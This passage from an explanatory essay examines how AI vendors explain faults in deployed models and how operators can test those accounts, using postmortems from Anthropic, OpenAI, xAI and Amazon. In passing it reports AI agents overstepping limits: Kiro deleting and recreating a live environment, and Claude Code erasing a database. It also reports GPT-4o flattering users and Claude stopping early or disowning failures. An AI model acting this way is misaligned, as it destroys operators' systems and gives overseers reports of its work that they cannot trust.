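# Vendor explanations of deployed AI behaviour and how operators can check or contest them

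## What a vendor's explanation claims and what would show it true

A vendor explanation is the account that a *vendor*, the company that builds or serves an AI product, gives when the product starts to behave oddly. The *operator* is the organisation or person that runs the product in its own work and depends on its behaviour, such as a retailer with a support chatbot or a programmer with a coding agent. Some explanations are long technical postmortems, and others are two lines from a support desk. Either way, the vendor is diagnosing its own product, holds most of the evidence and has a stake in the answer. The operator has to decide whether to rewrite its own instructions, wait for a repair, ask for its money back or change supplier.

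The European Commission's *Article 3* reproduces the definitions in the EU's AI Act, which calls the vendor a "provider" and a business using the product a "deployer". Confusingly, the Act's term "operator" covers both, along with importers and distributors.

### The layers of a deployed product

An operator always deals with a model as part of a larger system. The weights are the learned numbers that make up the model. The serving stack is the hardware and software that runs them. It routes each request to a server, caches work it can reuse, and picks each next token (a word or part of one) from the probabilities that the weights produce. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes the stack at Anthropic, which runs its Claude models on three families of chip and sells access through its own programming interface (API) and two cloud companies. The harness is the product software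 that gives the model its tools, memory and defaults; Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is one example. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's text. Settings include how long the model reasons before it answers. The operator adds its own prompt, attached documents and customers' messages.

With a hosted model, only the vendor and its partners can change the weights or the serving stack. The operator sees neither, though it may get an identifier for the backend configuration. For example, Microsoft's *Reproducible output* documents a "system fingerprint", a string in the model's response that represents this configuration. An operator can use it to notice that something changed, but not to learn what.

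Harnesses and system prompts vary more. An operator building on an API writes its own, while one that buys a finished product gets the vendor's and often cannot read them. Gizmodo's *The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us* reported that outsiders could read OpenAI's instructions to its GPT-5.5 model in the coding tool Codex only because OpenAI had published them while open-sourcing the tool. Operators can often change settings, though few people do. In March 2026 Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort in Claude Code, then added notices showing users how to raise it again. Most users kept the lower default, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*.

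The vendor also lacks some information about its deployed system. Anthropic's privacy rules limit when its engineers can read customers' conversations, and the company gave this as one reason its 2025 diagnosis took so long. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards institute NIST, quotes an earlier finding that "developers, hosts and providers have only partial information" once a system is in use.

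A model's name does not guarantee consistent answers. Anthropic has promised in its documentation that models with the same snapshot date, the date in a version's name, "are identical across all platforms and do not change". But in August and September 2025 Claude Sonnet 4 gave some users worse answers, and Anthropic traced the problem to the serving stack. If that account is right, the model's weights stayed the same.

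### Four claims in one account

A vendor's explanation usually presents four claims as one account: what happened, which layer caused it, why that layer failed, and that the fault is gone. Showing what happened requires a record of dated inputs and outputs, including enough from before the change to serve as a baseline. Identifying the layer requires a comparison in which only that layer differs. The best evidence for why it failed is an ablation, in which someone removes the suspected cause and checks whether the behaviour stops. Only a later retest on the same inputs can show that the fault is gone.

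OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) is a useful example because the company gave separate evidence for each step of its explanation. Its models had started mentioning goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. To show the change, OpenAI counted words and found that "goblin" appeared in ChatGPT's answers 175% more often after the release of GPT-5.1. To find where the mentions were concentrated, it compared groups of users. People who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, or roughly 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. OpenAI also addressed a rival explanation, noting that the mentions should have been spread more evenly if the models had merely picked up an internet trend.

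That comparison left two possible causes. The Nerdy system prompt asked for playful language, which alone might have produced the creatures, or training might have put the habit into the weights. OpenAI tracked mentions of the creatures during training, with and without the prompt, and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases. It also audited the reward signals, the scores used in training to make some kinds of answer more likely. The signal built for the Nerdy personality scored answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than other answers to the same problem in 76.2% of the datasets.

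This is good evidence about the cause, but it falls short of an ablation. OpenAI described no model retrained without that signal, and wrote only that the evidence "suggests" transfer from the Nerdy training. The repair had mixed results. Mentions fell after OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, but they returned with GPT-5.5, whose training had begun before anyone found the cause. OpenAI then added an instruction to Codex to suppress them. It also published a command that starts Codex without the instruction, so any user can run an ablation to test whether the instruction is the only thing suppressing the habit.

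So evidence for one claim does not establish the next. A fault in any of several layers could have caused the rise in goblins, and finding the layer did not identify the mechanism. Identifying the mechanism correctly did not show that the repair had reached every model. A successful repair does not reliably identify the cause either. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, that had made it flatter its users. If a rollback works, the cause was somewhere in the update. But OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists several changes in that update, each of which had looked beneficial individually, and a rollback removes them all at once. OpenAI seems right to have called its view of how they combined an "early assessment".

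xAI gave much less in May 2025, after its chatbot Grok had brought up South African racial politics in unrelated conversations on the social network X. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reprints the company's statement, which blames an "unauthorized modification" of the system prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. That supplies a time and a layer. As VentureBeat noted, xAI named nobody and did not show exactly what had changed. Grok told users that a rogue employee had done it, but a chatbot's reply about the history of its own prompt is just more generated text and no record of who edited what. xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change in February, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). If both accounts are true, whatever xAI did after February left the way open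 for May.

The set of models that a repair needs to cover can also change. On 12 September, Anthropic updated its status page, *Model output quality* (2025), to add Opus 3 to the models affected by one of the faults. Ten minutes later, it announced that it had identified the root causes and deployed mitigations. An operator who had retested Sonnet 4 and found it working properly would have learned nothing about Opus 3.

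### The usual explanations and what each predicts

Vendors use a fairly small number of explanations. Each, if true, should produce a distinct pattern in when the problem starts, who encounters it and what ends it.

| Explanation | When it starts | Who meets it | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving fault | At a deployment or routing change, with no new model version | Some requests and not others, often by platform or server; the same input can pass and then fail | The vendor's rollback; sometimes a move to another platform |
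| Changed setting | Abruptly, with a product release | Everyone on the default; people who chose their own value escape | Restoring the old value |
| Effect of training | With a new model version | Everyone on that version, in any harness, though some contexts bring it out more | Returning to the old version; a prompt may mask it |
| Unauthorised change | Abruptly, with no release to match | Everyone whose requests pass through the altered part | Reversing the edit; it can recur while access stays open |
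| Partner's fault | When the partner changes something, or when the vendor exposes an old defect | Only traffic that uses the partner's component | The partner's fix, or a way round the component |
| User error | After the operator's own edit, new data or new kind of use | That operator alone | Undoing the edit, on any model version |
| Normal variation | No start date; a long record has similar bad days in it | Scattered, without pattern | Nothing in particular; the rate drifts back |

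The rows are less distinct in practice. One of the 2025 faults sent some short requests to servers that Anthropic had configured for very long inputs. In the worst hour, this affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. The routing was "sticky", so a user whose request went to a wrong server was likely to have follow-up messages sent there too. One programmer could repeatedly get poor responses while a colleague saw nothing wrong, which from outside looks very much like user error.

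A partner's fault can be hard to disentangle from the vendor's own. Another of the 2025 faults lay in the compiler that translates Anthropic's code for Google's TPU chips. The defect was latent, and a workaround from December 2024 had been hiding it. Anthropic removed the workaround in August 2025, believing that it had solved the underlying problem, and some models began to lose the most probable next word from consideration. The compiler was defective and Anthropic's deployment set the defect off, so "our partner's bug" and "our change" would both have been true. (Anthropic called all three faults infrastructure bugs and did not shift the blame.)

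A vendor's claim that a change was unauthorised is hard for an outsider to check, because the change leaves the same trace in a product's output as one that a manager approved. Testing can't tell the two apart. Distinguishing them requires the edit history and the review record, and the vendor holds both. An operator can therefore confirm that the prompt was the layer at fault and still have no evidence about whether the change was unauthorised.

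Vendors tend to offer normal variation as their first explanation, and they can sincerely believe it and be wrong. In both 2025 and 2026, Anthropic found early complaints hard to distinguish from ordinary user feedback, and both times the complaints turned out to reflect real faults.

### A worked example: the refused refunds

A hypothetical retailer runs its support assistant on a vendor's model through an API. Until Monday, the assistant approved refunds for customers who returned goods within 30 days with a receipt. On Tuesday, it starts refusing some customers who meet the same conditions. The vendor's support desk replies that the model is following the retailer's prompt, which tells the assistant to "guard against refund abuse", and that the retailer should reword that line.

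One possible cause is that a colleague at the retailer edited the prompt, or the returns policy that the assistant reads, on Monday evening. A second is that the model changed while its name stayed the same, and the new version might interpret the old line about abuse more strictly. Some vendors offer aliases, which are names that point to the newest dated snapshot. According to the September 2025 version of Anthropic's *Models overview*, Anthropic typically moved aliases to a new snapshot within a week of its release. Practice differs by model generation, and Anthropic now describes undated names such as claude-sonnet-4-6 as pinned. A third possible cause is a serving fault that degrades the responses to some requests.

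The retailer can tell the three apart by replaying old cases. It takes fifty refund requests that the assistant approved last week and, using that week's prompt and policy, sends each one ten times to the alias and ten times to the older dated snapshot. It then repeats the test with Tuesday's prompt and policy.

- If a colleague's edit is to blame, last week's material passes under both names and Tuesday's fails under both.
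- If the alias moved, last week's material fails under the alias and passes under the old snapshot.
- If the serving stack is at fault, the same request passes on some tries and fails on others whichever prompt goes with it, and the failures bunch by hour, session or platform.

In the last case, a serving fault that affects only the new snapshot's servers will look like a moved alias, and the retailer would have to try the new snapshot on a second platform to tell them apart. The test also works only if the retailer kept last week's inputs and the vendor still offers the old snapshot.

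If the alias moved to a different model on Tuesday, the vendor's diagnosis is half right, which makes it hard to contest. Rewording the line probably would stop the refusals, but the same wording had worked until Monday, before the model changed. If the retailer rewords the prompt and the refunds go through, it would be wrong to conclude that the prompt was at fault, because a fix can work without addressing the cause. OpenAI also used a prompt to suppress its goblins, but attributed their origin to training.

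### Why a learned system makes this harder

In ordinary software, an engineer can settle a dispute like the retailer's by finding the faulty line of code, such as a refund limit typed as 3 days instead of 30. A language model's weights contain no line that sets its refund policy. Its behaviour comes from a very large set of numbers acting on the whole input, and searching those numbers for a cause is still a research problem.

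This makes even ordinary bugs harder to find. In March and April 2026, Claude Code had a caching bug. After a session had been idle for an hour, the code should have cleared the model's old reasoning once, but it cleared it on every turn for the rest of the session. Users saw the assistant become forgetful and choose odd tools, symptoms that didn't suggest a caching problem. The change had passed human and automated code review and several kinds of test. Two unrelated experiments also made the bug hard for staff to reproduce, and Anthropic took over a week to confirm the cause.

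Output also varies from run to run. Rao and colleagues note that a system may show a range of behaviours under the same input conditions, and Microsoft does not guarantee identical results even when the operator fixes the random seed. A single replay is therefore weak evidence. If the assistant wrongly refuses one valid refund in ten, a single try will miss the fault 90% of the time, while twenty tries will show it at least once about 88% of the time. A vendor that writes "we could not reproduce the issue" may be reporting honestly on too few tries. Statistical tests can help determine how many tries are enough.

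A decline can also have several causes at once. The three changes behind the 2026 complaints affected different slices of traffic on different dates, so together they looked like one broad, inconsistent decline. One was a system prompt line that capped the length of Claude's messages, and weeks of testing had shown no harm from it. An ablation, which here means removing prompt lines one at a time, can detect only what its evaluations measure. When Anthropic later ran ablations with a broader set of evaluations, one evaluation showed a 3% drop, and the company concluded that the line had hurt coding quality "in combination with other prompt changes".

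Removing one suspected change at a time can also mislead. If two changes cause a fault only when combined, removing either one fixes it, so each looks like the sole cause. If either change is enough to cause the fault by itself, removing just one leaves the fault in place, so neither looks like a cause. Testing every combination would settle the question, but the number of combinations doubles with each additional change, reaching 1,024 for ten changes.

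## What vendors gain and lose by explaining faults

An operator who asks a vendor why a product has changed is in much the same position as a motorist at a garage. The mechanic who diagnoses the fault also sells the repair, and the motorist often can't judge the diagnosis even after the car is running again. Economists call such goods and services credence goods. Michael Darby and Edi Karni added this category in 1973 to the existing categories of search goods, which buyers can judge before they pay, and experience goods, which they can judge by using them. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (2011) lists software among the prime examples, alongside repairs, medical treatment and taxi rides in an unknown city.

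*On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) describes three ways an expert can fail a customer. The expert may sell a cheap repair that doesn't solve the problem (undertreatment), sell an expensive one when a cheap one would do (overtreatment), or charge for work that was never done (overcharging). These have rough equivalents in AI. A vendor undertreats if it masks a training fault with a line in the system prompt, and overtreats if it moves an operator to a more expensive model when changing a setting would have fixed the problem. Overcharging would mean selling the full service and quietly delivering less, as some users accused Anthropic of doing to save computing power.

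Unlike garages, AI vendors rarely charge for repairs. A vendor gains from a wrong diagnosis mostly by shifting the expense to someone else. If it blames the operator's prompt, the operator's staff have to fix the problem and any discussion of a refund ends.

In Dulleck and Kerschbamer's model, the market keeps experts honest under three conditions. Customers must be alike. Having one expert do both the diagnosis and the repair must be so much cheaper than using two that the customer stays with the first. Finally, either the customer must be able to verify which repair the expert carried out, or a liability rule must protect the customer from a repair too limited to fix the problem. Asking a mechanic for the replaced part is one way to verify a repair, but the vendor of a hosted model has no such part to hand over. The operator's nearest substitute is a set of dated transcripts and a retest,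 which can show that the behaviour changed but not what the vendor did to change it.

Researchers can measure how often experts abuse this position if they know the right diagnosis beforehand. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer (2020), in *Credence goods in the literature*, summarise an experiment by Gottschalk and colleagues in which one patient visited 180 dentists in Switzerland. The patient needed no treatment, but 50 of the dentists (27.8%) recommended some. The review counts every such recommendation as fraudulent. That seems too quick, because a dentist can honestly misjudge a healthy tooth. However, the rate was significantly higher when the patient appeared to have low socio-economic status, and simple misjudgement of the same teeth shouldn't depend on that. (Some dentists may have expected a poorer patient to have worse teeth, and seen what they expected.)

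### When silence is bad news

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of a well-known argument in 1981 that sellers will reveal bad news even when no one forces them to. Suppose that a hundred vendors have each had an incident, and each knows how sound its product now is on a scale from 0 to 100, with the scores spread evenly. A vendor can prove its score for free or say nothing, but it can't fake a proof. If all the vendors stay silent, buyers assume the average score, which is 50, so every vendor above 50 does better by publishing. The vendors that are still silent then average 25, so those between 25 and 50 publish too, and the average falls to 12.5. This continues until only the worst vendors have nothing to gain by publishing, and buyers can safely assume that a silent vendor has the lowest possible score.

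Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that the argument fails if buyers don't know whether the seller has the information. Suppose that 25 of the hundred vendors haven't finished investigating. They have no score to publish, and they can't prove that they have none. Their products still average 50, so a vendor that knows its own score is 20 can stay silent and pass for one of them. The process now stops at a score of about 33. Of the 75 vendors that know their scores, the 25 below that point stay silent, and they average about 17. Together with the 25 that don't know, the silent group averages about 33, so only vendors that score above 33 gain by publishing. If buyers believe that 99 vendors in a hundred know their scores, the cut-off drops to about 9.

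AI vendors are usually in Dye's situation. "We are still investigating" is often true. Anthropic, for example, needed more than a week to confirm the caching bug in Claude Code. An operator can't tell whether a vendor doesn't know the cause or is withholding it, but it can ask about something the vendor must know. The retailer with the refused refunds might ask whether its alias pointed to a different snapshot on Tuesday than on Monday. The vendor controls where the alias points, so a refusal to answer would be much stronger evidence that it is withholding something than silence about why the model became stricter.

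The sellers in Grossman's and Milgrom's models also can't lie. But if an operator can't check what a support desk's email says, a vendor with a serious fault can write the same thing as a vendor with a trivial one.

### When a milder cause pays

A vendor that knows the true cause of a fault might name a milder one instead. Doing so saves the vendor S by avoiding refunds, lost sales and awkward questions. But there is a probability p that someone later proves the account false. The vendor then loses L, which includes the refunds it had avoided, the business of customers who leave, and legal costs. On average, the vendor gains from the milder account when S is greater than p times L.

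If S is $2 million and L is $20 million, the vendor breaks even at a 10% chance of exposure. Suppose the fault affected 40 operators, and each has a small, independent chance of both holding records good enough to disprove the vendor's account and publishing them. The vendor is exposed if even one operator does both.

| Chance for each operator | p, the chance that at least one exposes it | p × L | Vendor's average gain from the milder account |
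|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4% | $0.8m | $1.2m |
| 0.25% | 10% | $1.9m | $0.1m |
| 1% | 33% | $6.6m | −$4.6m |
| 5% | 87% | $17.4m | −$15.4m |

The numbers are invented, but the example illustrates how records can matter even when few operators keep them. If one operator in a hundred can disprove the milder account, the vendor would be foolish to give it. The other 99 benefit without keeping records, which is a reason to expect that too few operators will keep them. Assuming independence is generous, since operators who run the same weak test will all miss the same fault. p depends on proof, so a thousand angry posts without a dated baseline may barely change it.

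A higher p doesn't guarantee a true explanation, either. The vendor can give a vague one, such as "we resolved an issue affecting some users", which is hard to disprove and does the vendor little harm if disproved. The operator then has to interpret what the vendor hasn't said, as when the vendor gives no explanation.

### What pushes each way

Refunds and liability raise S. So does a planned share offering, because news of a serious fault could lower the price of the whole company. Trade secrets create a different kind of pressure because they give vendors a reason to withhold even good news.

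Anthropic gave this reason openly in November 2026, the month it planned to sell shares to the public. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had written a report of about 100 pages on how fast the company's development was accelerating. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, called the material commercially sensitive and said publishing it could give others a road map for going faster. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. The report was about speed, not a fault, but the same reasons would apply to a postmortem that revealed how a company trains its models. The reasons may well be sincere, since Anthropic had invited METR in and the published findings included the criticism that the company's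 own public risk report understated the acceleration.

The need to fix a fault gives a vendor some reason to explain it truthfully, because a vendor that gets the cause wrong will probably see the fault again. But only the engineers need the true diagnosis, so a company can fix the real cause and publicly give a different one.

Those engineers have to write down the real cause of a fault in order to fix it. A court can later order the company to hand over those documents, so repairing the fault raises p. Delay weakens this effect, since a lawsuit can take years and the people who approved the public wording may have left by then.

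The prospect of repeat business doesn't always keep sellers honest. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer report that in Schneider's 2012 experiment, more than half of the repairs that garages made during undercover visits were unnecessary. Schneider also varied whether he looked like a one-time customer or a possible regular, and this made no significant difference to how the garages treated him. However, Rasch and Waibel, using the German Automobile Association's checks on garages, found that garages had more incentive to overcharge when they cared little about their reputation or were in a critical financial situation.

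Customers may also reward a favourable answer over an accurate one. Hubbard (2001) found in *How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?* that California motorists were 30% more likely to return to an emissions-testing firm that had passed their car than to one that had failed it, although an accurate test would sometimes fail the car. An operator would probably rather hear that the vendor caused a fault and has fixed it than that the operator's own prompt was to blame, so a vendor anxious to keep a large account might accept blame for a fault it didn't cause.

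### Lies, short searches and honest mistakes

The S, p and L model covers a vendor that knows the truth. If the vendor is wrong to blame the retailer's prompt, the retailer could still get the same email as before in any of three cases. The support engineer may know that the alias moved and be hiding it. The engineer may have reworded the prompt, seen the refunds go through and closed the ticket, because the first cause found was also the cheapest for the vendor. Or the engineer may have run a careful comparison and missed a fault that appears only in some sessions.

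Most of the theory of credence goods deals with the first case. Dulleck and Kerschbamer set aside experts who are less able, or who put too little effort into diagnosis without the customer seeing it, because they consider these problems less specific to such markets. For AI faults, short searches may well be the more common problem. They can happen without anyone deciding to deceive, if a team keeps looking when its first finding would be expensive and stops when it would be cheap.

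A short search is also harder to deter. A vendor that stopped early can truthfully say that it believed its own explanation, and customers may forgive it. If that reduces L from $20 million to $5 million, the break-even chance of exposure rises from 10% to 40%. Records that give a 33% chance of exposure would then deter the lie but not the short search. Punishing only deliberate falsehood therefore gives a vendor some reason not to look too closely. Penalties barely reduce honest mistakes, and the remedy for those is more time, better tools or a second investigator.

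To tell the three apart, an outsider needs the vendor's working records: which tests the engineers ran, what they had found by the time the vendor issued its statement, and why they stopped. A long series of explanations from one vendor might also help, because honest mistakes should sometimes go against the vendor's interest. That evidence is still ambiguous, because if most complaints really do come from users' own errors, a fair-minded support desk will start with that explanation and make most of its mistakes in the vendor's favour.

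### Amazon, Kiro and "user error"

In February 2026 Amazon and the Financial Times disagreed publicly about an outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, the newspaper cited four people familiar with the matter, who said that in mid-December engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, change a system that customers use. Kiro's solution was to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. Amazon replied that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", not AI. It said the event had affected only Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer had enquired about it.

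Amazon was both vendor and operator in this case, and it blamed a user on its own staff. That embarrassed AWS but kept the blame off Kiro. Amazon sells Kiro by monthly subscription, as Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* pointed out, and had set a goal of 80% weekly use among its employees.

The two accounts overlap more than the dispute suggested. Amazon told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default. The newspaper reported that AWS gave the tools the same permissions as the people using them, and that the engineers hadn't needed a second person's approval. In its post, Amazon neither confirms nor denies that Kiro deleted the environment. If both accounts are right, the outage required both the loose permissions and the agent's choice to delete the environment, and each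 side named only one of these as the cause.

Amazon's best argument was that the same thing could happen with any developer tool or a manual change. That is true, but it doesn't show that the tool made no difference. The useful comparison is how often agents and engineers with the same permissions delete something they shouldn't. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but its public statements on the outage include no error rates. According to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, AWS wrote an internal report on the cause but never published it.

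The repairs are weak evidence about the cause. After the incidents, AWS made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. This fits a diagnosis of user error quite well, since a second reviewer is a sensible remedy for loose permissions whatever tool is in use, though The Decoder thought the timing fit poorly with that diagnosis. A more awkward safeguard is the "enhanced training on AI-assisted troubleshooting" listed in AWS's statement to Sherwood News, which published *Amazon’s AI bots have been behind multiple AWS outages*. Such training is odd if the involvement of AI was, in Amazon's word, a "coincidence". Amazon's own post doesn't mention it.

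The sides also disagreed about whether there had been a second outage. AWS referred to "these brief events" in its statement to Sherwood News, while Amazon's post called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". According to GeekWire's *Amazon pushes back on Financial Times report*, an AWS spokesperson then said the second event had happened elsewhere in Amazon. Amazon's denial therefore covered only AWS, though it sounded broader.

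A similar dispute followed in March, after four serious incidents on Amazon's retail website in one week. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the Financial Times had seen two versions of an internal document. The first named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents, but someone deleted the phrase before the meeting about the document. Amazon replied in a post that only one incident had involved AI tools, that none had involved AI-written code, and that even in that one "the cause was unrelated to AI". It also said that an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. These statements are consistent only if "the cause" means the weakness that let one mistake spread so far, and not the bad advice that led to the mistake. The deletion doesn't show whether an employee removed an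 embarrassing truth or corrected an early guess.

User error is sometimes the correct explanation. In *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database*, Nolan (2026) describes an engineer, Alexey Grigorev, whose Claude Code session erased a live website and a database with years of course data. Grigorev traced this to a setup mistake on a new laptop and wrote that he had "over-relied on the AI agent". He had good reason to blame the tool, so his diagnosis deserves more trust than the same words from Anthropic would. It explains how the agent could reach the live system, but not why the agent went ahead with the deletion, which is a question about the model and its harness. Anthropic had not responded to Nolan's request for comment when the article appeared.

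## The complaints about Claude in 2025 and 2026

Many customers complained that Anthropic's Claude had got worse in August 2025, and again in spring 2026. Both times the company eventually published a postmortem that admitted faults. In 2025 almost all the evidence came from Anthropic. In 2026 an operator had kept two months of logs, and an analysis of them appeared three weeks before the postmortem, so outsiders can compare the two accounts and check some of the arithmetic.

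### Three serving faults in 2025

Anthropic reported more faults as it investigated the 2025 problems. Its first notice, reprinted in Simon Willison's *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, described one. A change to the serving stack had made some of Opus 4.1's answers worse for 56.5 hours between 25 and 28 August, and Opus 4 turned out to have the same problem. Willison, a programmer who blogs about language models, thought the notice was notable because complaints that a model has got worse often turn out to be unfounded. On 9 September, Anthropic wrote on its status page that it had found two separate faults, in Sonnet 4 and Haiku 3.5. Its postmortem of 17 September described three overlapping faults.

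| Fault | Dates | Models | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | From 5 August; Anthropic began deploying the fix on 4 September | Sonnet 4 | 0.8% of requests at first and 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August; at most 0.18% on Amazon Bedrock and under 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI |
| Corrupted output | 25 August to 2 September | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | Anthropic's own platform only; no share published |
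| Faulty token selection | From 25 or 26 August; rollbacks on 4 and 12 September | Haiku 3.5 confirmed; Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 suspected | Anthropic's own platform only; no share published |

Corrupted output was the easiest of these problems for a user to recognise. A misconfiguration on the TPU servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that did not belong in the answer. A user who wrote in English might get a Thai word mid-sentence, or an obvious syntax error in code.

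The token-selection fault, which involved the TPU compiler, was much harder to see. Claude's models run across many chips at once, which makes a full sort of the possible next tokens slow, so Anthropic used an approximate method that was supposed to make mistakes only among the least likely tokens. The chips also did some of the arithmetic at 16-bit precision and some at 32-bit, so two operations could give different results for which token was the most probable, and that token could be dropped from the list. In August, Anthropic's engineers fixed this mismatch and removed the old workaround for it. That exposed a separate defect in the approximate method, which sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. Even switching on debugging tools could change whether the fault appeared. Anthropic has since moved to an exact method, which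 is slightly less efficient.

How serious the routing fault sounded depended heavily on the measure Anthropic chose. On 9 September the company wrote that the fault had affected "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests. Eight days later it added that about 30% of Claude Code users in that period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Both statements can be true. If each request has an independent 0.8% chance of being misrouted, a user who sends 45 requests has a 30% chance of at least one misrouted request. (This is a simplification, because the error rate rose and the sticky routing clustered the errors.) An operator who hears that a fault affected a small share of requests should also ask what share of customers it reached.

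The word "resolved" in a status notice also needs careful reading. The status page gave 4 September as the end of the routing fault, but according to the postmortem, Anthropic did not finish rolling out the fix to its own platform and Vertex AI until 16 September, and to Bedrock until 18 September. An operator who read the notice on 9 September and retested immediately could still have encountered the fault.

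Anthropic also became less certain about one of its findings. On 9 September it listed Sonnet 4 among the models affected by what appears to be the token-selection fault. By 17 September it had tried at length to reproduce that fault on Sonnet 4, failed, and rolled back the change as a precaution. Reporting this was honest, but it fits poorly with the postmortem's claim that users' problems were "due to infrastructure bugs alone". The evidence shows three real bugs but does not quite establish that they caused every complaint.

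### Why Anthropic was slow to see them

The complaints began in early August, and Anthropic opened its investigation late in the month. Before a release, it ran benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance checks, and tried changes on a small group of users. These checks missed the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, according to Anthropic. For example, a coding agent may write a syntax error, see the error message and correct it. It would then pass a test that scores only the finished program.

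The tests also had little chance of reaching the bad servers. At the initial misrouting rate of 0.8%, less than one question in a 100-question benchmark would have reached them on average. Anthropic tested its systems regularly but did not continuously evaluate quality on the servers customers were using, and it promised to start doing so.

Anthropic's privacy rules made it harder to diagnose problems from users' complaints, particularly when users had not submitted the conversation as feedback. A user who complained only on social media gave Anthropic no transcript to examine. The reports Anthropic did receive described different symptoms on different platforms.

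Nobody connected the complaints to the right change. Negative reports spiked on 29 August, the day Anthropic adjusted how it balanced load between servers. The adjustment was routine and contained no defect for an engineer to find, but it sent more requests through a routing fault that had existed since 5 August.

### Whose analysis was it?

Anthropic's 2025 remedies mostly concerned the serving stack. The faults it admitted in 2026 were in the Claude Code harness. A customer was the first to publish detailed measurements of the decline.

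On 2 April 2026, according to VibeCodeHQ's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse*, the account stellaraccident posted an issue on Claude Code's public GitHub page, with a title that called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks". The account belongs to Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD. PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* explains that she had linked to the account from a LinkedIn post three weeks earlier. Journalists mostly credited the issue's analysis to her, but TechRadar's *Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks* credited it to AMD.

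A commenter called noxa then wrote on the discussion site Hacker News, "I'm the author of the report in there", and linked to a script on the GitHub account of Ben Vanik, another programmer. The same account hosts the full text, benvanik (2026), *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, with a note that Claude had produced it "based on my extensive data". Agent Hypervisor's *Thinking Depth Regression* (2026), an engineer's chronicle of the dispute, credits Laurenzo with filing the issue and Vanik with the data analysis. noxa is therefore almost certainly Vanik, and Laurenzo posted an analysis that Claude had written from Vanik's logs.

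The numbers describe one exceptionally heavy user on four software projects, not a sample of AMD's engineers, which limits how far they generalize. Laurenzo wrote that every senior engineer on her team had reported similar experiences, which is useful corroboration, but she gave no measurements for them.

### What the logs contained

Vanik's logs cover 6,852 session files from 30 January to 1 April. They contain 234,760 tool calls, which are single actions such as reading or editing a file, and 17,871 blocks of reasoning. The main finding is that Claude came to read much less code before changing it. It read 6.6 files for every edit until 12 February, but only 2.0 between 8 and 23 March. The share of edits to files it had not recently read rose from 6% to 34%, and Vanik interrupted it more than six times as often per thousand tool calls.

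Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) raised a rival explanation, habituation, in which users get used to a product that once amazed them and start to notice its flaws. Habituation could explain some of the report's figures, such as the rise in frustrated words in Vanik's prompts, but it is a poor explanation for the software opening files less often.

The estimate of how much Claude was reasoning is more indirect. The reasoning text began to disappear from the logs on 5 March and was gone by 12 March, but each block still carried a signature. McCanna's *The text in Claude Code's "Extended Thinking" output is not authentic* explains that the signature contains the reasoning in encrypted form and that only Anthropic holds the key. Encryption hides a text's content but usually reveals its approximate length. In 7,146 blocks with both text and signature, the two lengths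 had a correlation of 0.971, where 1 would be a perfect straight line. Vanik's report uses this correlation to estimate that the median block was about 2,200 characters up to 8 February, 720 in late February and 600 after 12 March.

Nobody outside Anthropic can check that the signatures kept the same format after the text disappeared from the logs. The character counts are also uncertain, since McCanna notes that the readable text is only a summary of the reasoning. But most of the estimated fall came in February, when every log still included the text, so that part of the estimate does not depend on any change to the signatures in March.

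Other parts of the analysis are less reliable than their precise numbers make them seem. The report's percentages imply that the good period contains only about 1,160 edits, against about 14,900 in the bad one. The report also gives an 80-fold rise in requests to Anthropic's servers from February to March for the same human effort, a figure that Agent Hypervisor repeats. This figure can't be right as it stands, because the same table lists 5,608 prompts from Vanik in February but only 1,498 requests, and nearly every prompt should cause at least one request. The February request logs are probably incomplete, which would inflate the increase.

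The count of "stop-hook violations" has a similar problem, because Vanik wrote the script that produced it in response to the behaviour it counts. The script was meant to catch Claude when it tried to stop early or disown a failure, and it fired 173 times after 8 March and never before. Vanik had already corrected Claude six times for disowning failures before that date, so the behaviour was not entirely new.

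His work had changed too. In February he ran one to three sessions at a time on two parts of a codebase. By early March he was running five to ten or more at a time across ten projects, with agents that started other agents. An agent given a different task on a new project might well read and edit in different proportions, even if the model were the same.

### Cherny's two replies

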